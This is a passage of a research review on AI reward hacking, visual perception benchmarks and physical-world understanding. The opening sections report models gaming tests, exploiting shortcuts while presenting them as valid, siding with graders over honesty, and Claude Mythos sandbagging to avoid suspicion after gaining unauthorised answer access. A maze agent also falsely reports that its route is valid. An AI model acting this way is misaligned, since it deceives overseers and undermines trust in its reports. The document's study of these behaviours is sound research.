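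Clear wording helped much less on longer tasks, which involved repairing real software spread over many files. GPT-5 gamed the tests on 66% of these tasks with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. Its rate fell from 54% to 9% when Zhong and colleagues let models end a run immediately by submitting a short message asking for human intervention. The strict instructions already included a request to stop, so this option added little information about what the user wanted. But it gave the model an alternative to failing again, and it also ended runs in which the model might have gamed the tests later. The effect was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

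*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer agents on data-analysis tasks that contain an optional shortcut. In one task, the agent predicts a number for each record, and every record belongs to an entity, such as a customer. Measured features account for 40% of the variation in the numbers, a quirk of each customer for another 40%, and noise for the remaining 20%. A model that uses only the features therefore leaves 60% of the variation unexplained. But each customer in the public test also appears four times in the training data, and the shortcut is to average those four values. The average captures the quirk and leaves about 25% of the variation unexplained (20% from noise in the new value and 5%, a quarter of 20%, from noise in the average). A hidden second test has new customers, for whom the shortcut is useless.

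Two language models judged the results and, on average, classed 57% of runs as gaming. The rates ranged from 21% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. The judges' definition of gaming included solutions that exploited the shortcut through ordinary optimisation, without any deliberate attempt to cheat. Half of the runs also had no rule against such shortcuts, and looking up customers' past purchases would be sensible for a shop whose customers come back.

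The other half of the runs are better evidence because their instructions ruled out gains from duplicates or overlapping entities and required agents to drop such solutions and report the problem. The average rate was still 54%, compared with 60% without the rule. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, with its rate falling from 62% to 38%, while four of the other models showed no significant change.

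Prasad and colleagues then had another model read what the agents wrote. In 43% of the runs that both judges had classed as gaming, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful method. In 17%, it wrote that the method was doubtful or invalid. The rule affected these descriptions more than it affected the solutions. Among 238 pairs of matched runs in which an agent gamed the task both with and without the rule, the share in which it called its method doubtful or invalid but submitted it anyway rose from 10% without the rule to 26% with it.

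### Missing context and disregarded context

These results separate two causes of loophole exploitation that the robot hand example did not. A system may be missing context because it lacks the information that would rule out the loophole or can't interpret it. It may also disregard known context, acting on something else even though it has the information and can use it. In either case, it may submit the same bad solution and get the same high score.

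The remedies differ. Missing context can be supplied through clearer instructions, better training examples or more background knowledge. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% is an example of this remedy working. Knowledge can help even an agent that takes no instructions. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent, trained first on videos of people playing, that found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and so earned the reward for the item. A version trained further on the opening minutes of human games did not do this. The researchers think that it already knew how to craft tools properly, and so could earn the larger rewards that require real tools.

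When a model has disregarded context, repeating the instruction may change only how the model describes what it did. The designer has to change what training rewards or close the loophole. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped the models from editing them, but it did not stop the models from writing code that handled the tests as special cases.

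*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two causes more directly. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

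A late version of o3, from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. An earlier version from the same run broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during training. Missing information about the developers' wishes doesn't explain this well, because both sets of documents described those wishes. The result applies to training snapshots, not to the o3 that OpenAI released.

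Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

### Knowing the intent and using it

o3 disowned its own solutions when METR asked about the user's intention, but the question may have prompted it to think about that intention for the first time. To answer, it only had to read the record of what it did and judge it, as it could judge a stranger's work. Its answer shows that it knows what the user intended, but not that it used this knowledge while it was tampering with the timer. The models that recognised a reversed rule in noughts and crosses but applied the usual one may also have failed to use what they knew. In Prasad's experiment, agents wrote a summary after finishing their solutions, so some of their doubts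 may have arisen only then.

When a model is asked about its priorities, its answer may be an attempt to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues include a transcript in which a model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that. They therefore changed the models' beliefs and measured what the models did, instead of asking about their priorities.

Text that a model writes while it works is better evidence than an answer it gives afterwards. In another of their transcripts, a user asks for an odd number while a block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model decides to disregard the request. They also cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That remark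 is hard to explain unless the model was representing, at that moment, that somebody would object.

Researchers picked these transcripts because they are striking, and many cases include no such written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any written reasoning about it.

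The remaining option is to look inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using that representation. To show that a model disregards its user in the full sense, researchers would need similar evidence that the network represents the user's intention while the model is exploiting the loophole.

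## Do current multimodal models see what people see easily?

Current multimodal models answer most simple questions about pictures correctly, but they still make mistakes when they count things, follow lines or compare similar shapes. These mistakes can make a model fail even when it has interpreted the user's request correctly. It is hard to say how often they happen. In the second half of 2026, three groups of researchers published tests made up of questions that people find easy, and the best scores were 98%, 66% and 11%.

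### How a picture becomes tokens

A multimodal model receives a picture as tokens, the lists of numbers that the software makes from small patches of the image. Suppose a model takes pictures of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and cuts them into patches of 32 by 32. Every full-size picture then becomes 1,024 tokens, whether it shows one cow or a football crowd. The software has to shrink a phone photograph 4,000 pixels wide to about a quarter of its width, so a four-pixel gap between two ropes becomes one pixel and may disappear. (Models differ in these sizes, and some use more tokens for larger pictures.)

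Someone counting sheep in a picture looks at one corner of the field, then at the next, and each eye movement brings in new detail. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, call this active observation. They point out that a multimodal model encodes the picture once and has no separate step for looking again, but they don't think this rules out active observation. While a model reasons in words, it can give weight to different tokens at each step, so it could in principle follow a rope by attending to one patch after another. But it couldn't recover a gap that disappeared when the picture was shrunk.

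A model might also describe the picture in words and then reason from the description. This works for two cats on a sofa but not for 20 scattered dots, which form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), each with its own distance and direction. Zhang and colleagues built their test, ActiveVision, from pictures like the dots, where any short description loses the information needed to answer.

### Ropes, fields and fabric patches

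ActiveVision has 17 kinds of task with five pictures each. In one, the model counts the separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph. In another, it follows a rope through a tangle and lists the labels along the way, and in a third it counts the fabric patches whose outline exactly matches a template. A program drew each puzzle first, so the researchers knew the right answer. An image generator then turned the drawing into something like a photograph. The generator can't have changed the counts often, because three people who did all 85 items averaged 96.1%.

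The best model solved nine of the 85. The table also includes results for three of the models when they could write and run their own programs to analyse the picture.

| | Without tools | With its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Average of three people | 96.1% | not tested |

On 85 items, the differences between 2% and 11% may be mostly luck. The gap between the models and the people is not.

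When GPT-5.5 answered without reasoning first, it got two items right whether or not the researchers included the picture. Letting it reason at length raised the cost per item almost a hundredfold but the score only to 10.6%. For Claude Fable 5, spending 31 times as much made no difference. A little more processing had corrected the experimental model that was confused about jars and glow sticks, but much more processing helped little or not at all here, so lack of thinking time is a poor explanation for these failures.

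Strict marking might explain some of the low scores, but many of the errors were not near misses. Zhang and colleagues accepted only exact answers, so a model that counted 19 areas out of 20 got no credit. On tasks that required an ordered list of labels or colours, however, the models usually lost the path within one or two steps, and none completed a list correctly. On counting tasks, they missed a larger share of the items when there were more to count. Difficulty with numbers is unlikely to explain this, since a Gemini model counted plain dots fairly reliably up to about 150. Areas of grassland are harder to count than dots because the model first has to work out where one area ends and the next begins.

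In two of the comparison tasks, models had to list the places where two panels differed. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 answered "none" nearly every time. It raised no false alarms but missed every real difference.

### When models measure the picture with code

The programs helped most with comparisons, because a program can cut out a shape and measure it, and least with following lines. Using programs, GPT-5.5 solved one of the 25 line-following items and Claude Fable 5 solved ten. Neither could count the loops in a tangle of rope.

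One failure shows how a sound method can go wrong on a realistic picture. The task was to count the enclosed areas in a net of strands and beads lying on cobblestones. If every part of such a net is connected and no strands cross except at beads, a formula of Euler's gives the answer:

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

The real net had 77 strands and 68 beads, so it enclosed 10 areas. The agent's program confused parts of the net with cracks between the stones. It found 67 strands and 56 beads, which gave 12 areas.

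In another case, an agent had to find which openings of a hedge maze were connected by a path. Its program mistook a shaded piece of hedge for a path and drew a route straight through it. The agent looked at the drawing, wrote that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model with poor vision can't tell when its code is wrong. This case fits, but the conclusion may be too sweeping. Claude Fable 5 got 3 items right without code and 43 with it, and some of that improvement probably came from spotting bad results and trying again.

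For these successes, the agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item and cost between $2.74 and $7.63, while a person needed about half a minute.

### Right every time

Results are much better on Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind built from elementary questions. In one picture, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, a neon sign has letters of different colours, and the model has to name the colour of every word's third letter. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try.

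Kelly and colleagues were more interested in what they call the reliability floor, which is how often a model is right every time across repeated tries and close variants. They grouped the 544 questions into 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). By this rule, the top five models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

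Each of the top five models solved every family at least once in four tries. They mostly had the competence needed, but their performance was inconsistent.

The two kinds of score also contain information about how the errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Raising 0.98 to the fourth power, for the four questions in a family, gives 0.92, which looks like an excellent match for its 92.4%. But this sum leaves out the repeated attempts. If each of the 16 answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, the chance of passing a family would be

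0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

GPT-6.2 Astra answered far more than 70% of the families without an error, so its errors can't be independent. It gave 16 answers for each of 136 families, or 2,176 in total, and 2.2% of them were wrong, which is about 48 errors. If those errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 41 families and leave about 70% with no errors. They actually affected about ten families, with four or five errors in each.

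GPT-6.2 Astra therefore has trouble with a few particular kinds of easy question and is close to perfect on the rest. Because its errors aren't random, asking the same question again is a weaker check than it seems, just as a second picture of a somersaulting Marine added little to the first.

Whether errors are independent or clustered also changes what a single-try score implies for long jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96–98% accuracy can fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would fail more than half of all 32-step jobs. If errors cluster in certain kinds of step, the model could run much longer on jobs without those steps, but would repeatedly fail at the same place on a job that includes one. Such repeated failures are easier to find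 in a trial run than independent errors.

Rojas reports that errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture accounted for 31%, and miscounting objects for another 23%. This is less lopsided than it sounds, because 58% of the questions come with a picture. But Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, as it did in ActiveVision.

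People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal writes that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher, although their scores also include the variations. If people made mistakes at random 9.2% of the time, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. They would probably do better than that, because some of their mistakes would tend to cluster on questions they find hard. Still, the exam gives no reason to think that an ordinary person would pass more families than GPT-6.2 Astra.

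### Questions that three people had to get right

Su, Lin and colleagues at ByteDance Seed (2026) went further in *HumanSightBench* to make sure that their questions were easy for people. They kept only questions that three adults had each answered correctly and independently within 60 seconds. They also removed questions that a model could answer without the picture. The remaining 2,876 questions cover reading text, interpreting charts, following lines and recognising mirror images, among many other tasks.

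GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. It scored 27.5% on counting, and no other model did better.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% generously counts a question as solved if at least one of three tries succeeds, so the share of single answers that were right can be lower. If the model had the same chance of success on every question, a 30% chance per try would be enough to produce this score, because 1 − 0.7³ is about 0.66. If it always succeeded on some questions and never on others, the share of correct answers would be 65.6%. The true share presumably lies between 30% and 65.6%, and the reliability floor is lower still.

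Some of the errors resemble miscounting the legs of altered animals. A speech bubble contained the meaningless word "cirto", and all four models in the example read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. Other errors look like a failure to put the parts of a picture together. People saw a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, but the models answered cat, tiger or fox.

A third example suggests that some of the questions may not be easy for people. The task was to count the rings that were exactly the same colour as a marked one, and the right answer was 106. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. These are poor answers, but a person would have to count nearly two rings a second to finish in the minute allowed, and three people would have to do it without a mistake. Su and colleagues say they removed questions that needed extensive counting, but at least this one seems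 to have remained.

### Why the scores disagree

The three tests differ in almost everything that affects a score.

| | Humanity's First Exam | ActiveVision | HumanSightBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 544, of which 316 have pictures | 85 | 2,876 |
| Selection | At least one error by a panel of five models | Kinds of task that need repeated looking | Questions that models found too easy removed |
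| Human check | Three of four raters correct | Three people took the test | All three reviewers correct |
| Needed for success | 16 correct answers out of 16 | One exact answer | One correct answer out of three |
| Best model | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Best score | 92.4% (97.8% on a single try) | 10.6% | 65.6% |

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a result. A model with an 80% chance of getting any answer right, independent of its other answers, would score 99% if one success in three tries were enough, 80% on a single try, and 3% if it needed 16 correct answers in a row.

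But the scoring rules can't explain why the scores in the table differ, because stricter rules should lower scores. Humanity's First Exam has the strictest rule and the highest score, while the best model on HumanSightBench failed a third of the questions even under the most lenient rule. The newer model accounts for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the questions.

Humanity's First Exam kept an original question if even one of the panel's 20 answers was wrong. The panel included a small, cheap model, so a question that the other models never missed could get in. Su and colleagues removed the questions that models had already mastered, which probably left a much harder set. They don't name those models or say how often a model had to be right before they dropped a question. Zhang and colleagues don't describe dropping any items that models solved. They chose whole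 types of task that they expected to be difficult for a system that looks only once, and generated the pictures for each type at random.

Choosing questions by their failures also lowers a score because some of those failures can be chance. Suppose a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each of 1,000 easy questions correctly. It will miss about 50. If a tester keeps only those 50, the model's score on them starts at zero. If the same model takes this test again, it will score about 95%, and anyone who compares the two results will wrongly conclude that it has improved enormously. When errors cluster, as GPT-6.2 Astra's do, the second score would rise less, because more of the 50 questions would be ones the model really can't do.

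An older test, Humanity's Last Exam, was filtered in the same way. Its makers tried expert questions on leading models and left out every question the models could answer, then released the collection in early 2025. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). The score was low partly because the makers had removed the questions that would have raised it. Google's Gemini 3 later scored 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which is far too high to be explained by luck on a second attempt.

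The comparison with people also has weaknesses. ActiveVision had three human participants, enough to show that its tasks are feasible but not how well people in general would do. HumanSightBench has no human average, and one would mean little because a question was included only if the reviewers answered it correctly. The reviewers could also zoom in on the original image, while some models received a resized one. Qwen-3.8 Max, which came second with 63.9%, received a resized image, and GPT-6 Astra received the full-size one. If resizing blurred small letters, Qwen-3.8 Max may have lost points because the letters were illegible in the image it received.

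The three scores therefore help show which operations are hard for models, but not how often a model will misread an ordinary photograph. Models had trouble counting on all three tests, despite the tests' different methods, and that agreement is more informative than any of the percentages.

### Newer models and older tests

Models are improving quickly on tests of this kind. HumanSightBench tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra, on full-size pictures.

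| Questions solved at least once in three tries | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% |
| Following lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |

The rise in line-following is too large to be due to chance, even though it rests on only 25 questions, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven and GPT-6 Astra 21. The comparison may favor GPT-6 Astra if GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models used to screen the questions, because the screening would then have removed some that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. But screening is unlikely to explain all of a rise from 37% to 66%, especially when the gains differ so much between skills.

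The latest models in ActiveVision's published results are from July 2026. GPT-5.5 couldn't follow the ropes in ActiveVision, but given the progress on HumanSightBench, a newer model might do considerably better, though counting is likely to take longer to improve.

Researchers designed three earlier visual tests, MMVP, MMStar and CV-Bench, so that models had to look at the picture and couldn't guess the answer from the question. MMVP concentrated on visual patterns that models of the time confused but people didn't. Zhang and colleagues now describe all three tests as largely saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

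This history gives some support to the view that visual failures are fixable, since newer models have overcome one set after another. There is always a current test on which models do badly, because researchers stop using tests that become too easy and search for questions that models still get wrong. Such a test is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit. A skill that stayed poor through several generations of models would be better evidence, and of the skills in these tests, counting comes closest.

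### The abilities these tests leave out

All three tests measure recognising what is there, one of the five abilities that make up situational understanding. Humanity's First Exam also uses its families to measure a second ability, staying consistent when irrelevant details change. ActiveVision and HumanSightBench don't measure consistency, because neither repeats a question with a slightly altered picture.

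None of them tests whether a model grasps the purpose of a task. Thirteen families in Humanity's First Exam require following strict instructions about wording or format, but a model can follow such instructions exactly without knowing what they are for. A guard who was told to report only people, and so ignored the moving box, would pass a test of this kind.

The tests also give no credit for expressing doubt, so a model that says it can't make out the rope gets the same zero as one that confidently names the wrong end. The scores therefore don't show which models can detect that their judgement is unreliable. The best evidence on this comes from ActiveVision's coding agents, which sometimes accepted their own mistakes even when they had a picture showing them. For someone relying on a model to watch a building, failing to detect mistakes may be a more serious weakness than the miscounting,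 because a person can check a doubtful answer only if the model flags it.

Humanity's First Exam barely tests the prediction of physical consequences. Four of its 136 families concern common sense about the physical world, such as gravity and the continued existence of hidden objects. Those four families contain 16 questions, all of them about text or a still picture.

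## Do current models grasp how physical objects behave?

Current models are better at calculating how objects behave than at predicting it from a picture or a video. The best of them solve research problems in theoretical physics, while video models still have trouble with short films of a ball and a brick. Both can be true because grasping physics involves several abilities.

Suppose a marble is rolling towards the edge of a table. A physics student can treat this as a word problem and calculate where the marble will land from its speed and the table's height. A toddler watching the scene can't calculate anything but can predict that the marble will fall. An adult may do both with one internal model of falling objects. If so, learning that the table is on the Moon should change both the adult's calculation and where they hold out a hand to catch the marble.

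### Physics problems in words

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished problems from current research with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess, and collected 50. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. In one, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the solver has to find the size of the disturbances that form just above the plate.

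GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of under $3. Without the web it solved 46, so it must have memorised much of the research literature. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. The problem it missed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that produces a given curve.

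Smaller models can now solve most textbook physics problems. On the university-level problems in *Physics* (2025), Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, scores 88.5%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 90.4%.

Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and asked a good question about it. Someone had also described each physical situation in words and numbers beforehand. The fluid problem states how fast and turbulent the flow is, so an agent can write a simulation and read off the answer. But a robot that sees a cup near the edge of a table has to estimate the cup's weight, the friction and the distances from what its camera shows.

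### Impossible videos

In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) adapted the floating-object experiments with babies to test AI models. They used a video game engine to make 1,416 videos of possible and impossible events. The videos test whether a model expects objects to keep existing when hidden, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and not pass through each other.

Every scene comes in four versions. In one version of a scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, hits a brick and changes direction. In another, it rolls straight through the brick. The remaining two versions show the same two movements without the brick, so the straight path is possible and the sudden turn is not. A model that uses only the ball's path, or only the presence of the brick, will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

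Three people rated each video, and their majority verdict was right for 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of a harder set whose answers the researchers keep secret. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.1% and GPT-4o 53.2%. Both models are several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would score.

Bordes and colleagues also tested V-JEPA 2, a network that Meta trained to predict missing parts of videos. It can't answer questions, so they measured the difference between what it predicted and what the video then showed. This difference should be larger for an impossible video than for the matching possible one. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% on the harder set.

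Its predecessor, V-JEPA, scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test, which used simple scenes, but only 54.7% here. Poor memory may explain part of the drop. The new videos last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away. If a model that takes in 16 frames at a time spreads them over the whole video, it gets one frame every 0.6 seconds and misses much of the movement. If the frames are closer together, the object may have disappeared before the first one. So a model that has learned that hidden objects persist might still fail because it has lost track of the object.

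Crude violations of physics are easier for models to detect. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a small video-predicting model whose measured surprise, in three simple environments, was higher when objects jumped to a random place.

Newer studies of IntPhys 2 use probes, which are small models trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a video is physically possible. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes of video generators and other video networks were right for roughly 55–68% of the videos, well below their results on older tests.

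However, the result depends heavily on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 scored 41% with the simplest probe and 78% with one that could compare different moments of the video. Shuffling the frames reduced the higher score by 24 points, so the second probe was using the order of events as well as the look of the scene. A low score may therefore mean the information is hard to extract, so a single figure for what V-JEPA 2 has learned about physics would be misleading.

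### Similar scores, different mistakes

V-JEPA 2 does almost as well as people on another test, Physion. Each video shows the beginning of a simulated event, such as a row of dominoes starting to fall, and the task is to predict whether two marked objects will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 8,000 of these videos and tested them on 1,200 others. About 100 people had also judged each of the test videos.

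| Type of event | V-JEPA 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | 75.6% | 63.8% |
| Containment | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| Towers | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| Collision | 83.8% | 80.3% |
| Dropping | 69.7% | 74.0% |
| Cloth | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| Dominoes | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9% | 87.7% |
| All | 73.2% | 74.2% |

Although the totals are nearly equal, the model's majority answer differed from the people's on 26.4% of the videos. When Li and colleagues split the people into two random halves, the halves differed on only 4.8%. (Each half pooled about 50 people, which evens out individual mistakes.)

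The model and the people disagreed on 26.4% of the videos. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 39% at the rates in the table (0.732 × 0.258 + 0.742 × 0.268 ≈ 0.39). So they seem to get some of the same videos wrong, but much less consistently than two groups of people do.

Li and colleagues suspect that people run the event forward in their heads, while the model relies on what such scenes usually lead to. The domino result fits this, because the outcome depends on a chain of events that hasn't happened when the video stops. The researchers also found that facts about the unseen part of the event, such as the length of the chain, predicted where the model and people would differ, while visible features barely did. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. A probe that is bad at using information about long chains could produce the same pattern, even if V-JEPA 2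 represents those chains well.

### Generated videos and real recordings

A video generator has to predict everything that happens in a scene, and researchers can compare its prediction with reality. Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ test to make this comparison in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They filmed 66 experiments, such as a ball rolling towards a rubber duck, from three angles. The generator is given a text description and the frame at the three-second mark, or in some cases the first three seconds of video. It then produces the next five seconds.

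Software then measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurs. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, because real events don't unfold in exactly the same way each time. The difference between the two takes shows how closely a perfect generator could be expected to match the real video.

Motamed's team found that how realistic a video looks is largely unrelated to how well it matches the real outcome. But *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports many faults in the test. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The description of the ball and the duck, for instance, did not indicate the ball's speed. In a scene where a duck stood on a table, the generator Wan 2.2 added a hand that reached in and touched the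 duck. It stopped adding the hand when the description specified that nothing else would happen.

Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, removed the irrelevant movement and revised the scoring. Wan 2.2 then fell from first to third among six generators, and P-Video fell from fourth to last. Four of the 15 pairs of generators changed order. Rankings from the original test are therefore unreliable, although the basic method of comparing a generated video with a real one still seems sound.

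### Imagining a moved object

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower kind of prediction on some of the strongest models of autumn 2026. The models are shown a picture, told how one object will move, and asked about the result. For example, if a bowl moves 12 centimetres to the left, which three of the marked objects will be closest to it? The real scenes came from videos of robots moving things on tables, so the researchers could work out the answers from what happened next. Twelve volunteers from their laboratory gave 403 answers for comparison.

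| Real scenes | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 88.4% | 85.3% | 77.2% |
| Relations, such as left or right | 94.2% | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Thresholds, such as within so many centimetres | 85.6% | 80.6% | 71.3% |

The models produced these scores at their lowest reasoning setting. Their lead was largest on thresholds, but two volunteers said that judging centimetres from a single picture felt unnatural. People rarely need to do this, since someone reaching for a bowl can look at it from several angles and adjust their hand as they reach.

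The volunteers often answered as if nothing had moved. They were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged, and 68.5% when it changed the answer. The models also had trouble imagining the movement, but less than the volunteers did. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.0 points higher when it saw a picture of the outcome instead of a description. GPT-6 Astra scored 3.1 points higher, even when it could reason at length beforehand.

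In simulated rooms, people scored 64.2%, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6%. The human score comes from only 120 answers, so the lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance. Showing the models the outcome didn't help here, which suggests that they had trouble judging distances in the picture rather than imagining the movement.

The comparison on real scenes is more reliable, but it has weaknesses too. The volunteers and the models answered different selections of questions, and the robot videos are public, so the models may have trained on them. FlowBench also tests geometry more than physics. One object slides to a new place without turning, and nothing bounces, spills or topples. A model can answer nearly all of the questions about real scenes without having learned that unsupported objects fall.

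Liu and colleagues found that PSI-0.6, which can both generate pictures and answer questions, did worse when it generated a picture of the outcome before answering. In the simulated rooms it scored 50.7% this way, compared with 55.7% when it answered directly. The generated pictures lost details that the questions depended on, such as the coloured dot marking a rubbish bin.

### How to test for a coherent model

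None of these tests shows whether a model applies the same knowledge in every situation. That is easier to study in a small world that researchers know completely. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the streets of Manhattan, which have 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on taxi rides, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north, north-west, east. The networks never saw a map and learned only to predict the next turn.

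Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, meaning that a street led that way. But this is weak evidence that the model has a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of the game Connect 4. Two players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

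The researchers therefore added two tests. The first checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The second checks whether it recognises continuations that are possible after one route but impossible after another that leads somewhere else. The researchers also forced some networks off course by replacing a share of their turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely.

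| Rides used for training | Legal next turns | Same-place test | Different-places test | Valid rides with 10% forced turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | almost 100% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random wandering | almost 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but it handled detours very poorly. It had rarely seen a taxi off the best route to its destination, so a forced turn put it in an unfamiliar situation. The network trained on random wandering had seen far more of these situations, and it handled detours well until the researchers forced most of its turns.

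Yet when Vafa and colleagues drew the streets implied by this network's rides, some ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added random errors to correct rides at the network's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered Manhattan's street map.

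### The map inside the network

Researchers who examine the internal activity of networks have often reached more favourable conclusions. Kenneth Li and colleagues, for example, trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then use a probe to read from a network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares, although the network had never been shown a board. Researchers have since found similar representations in networks trained on chess and mazes.

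A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. To rule this out, researchers change the internal representation and check whether the behaviour changes with it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) did this in *World Modeling in Transformers* with the taxi network that had produced the impossible streets. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Then they edited that activity to represent a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn from the new intersection more than half the time.

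The network also represented the streets. For 77% of streets, when Beckmann and colleagues activated the representation of one intersection and gave the network a direction to turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other. Another part worked like a compass pointing towards the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

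So this network did have a good map, and Beckmann and colleagues traced its mistakes to misidentifying its location. It stores thousands of intersections in a space too small to keep them fully separate, so activating one also partly activates others. Normally the correct one is activated much more strongly than the rest. But when a ride has already been long and is still far from its destination, that signal weakens, and the network may act as if it were somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the rides used to draw the map.

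A driver with a perfect map will still try to make turns that don't exist if he thinks he is on Broadway when he is on Fifth Avenue. A map reconstructed from his turns would include impossible streets.

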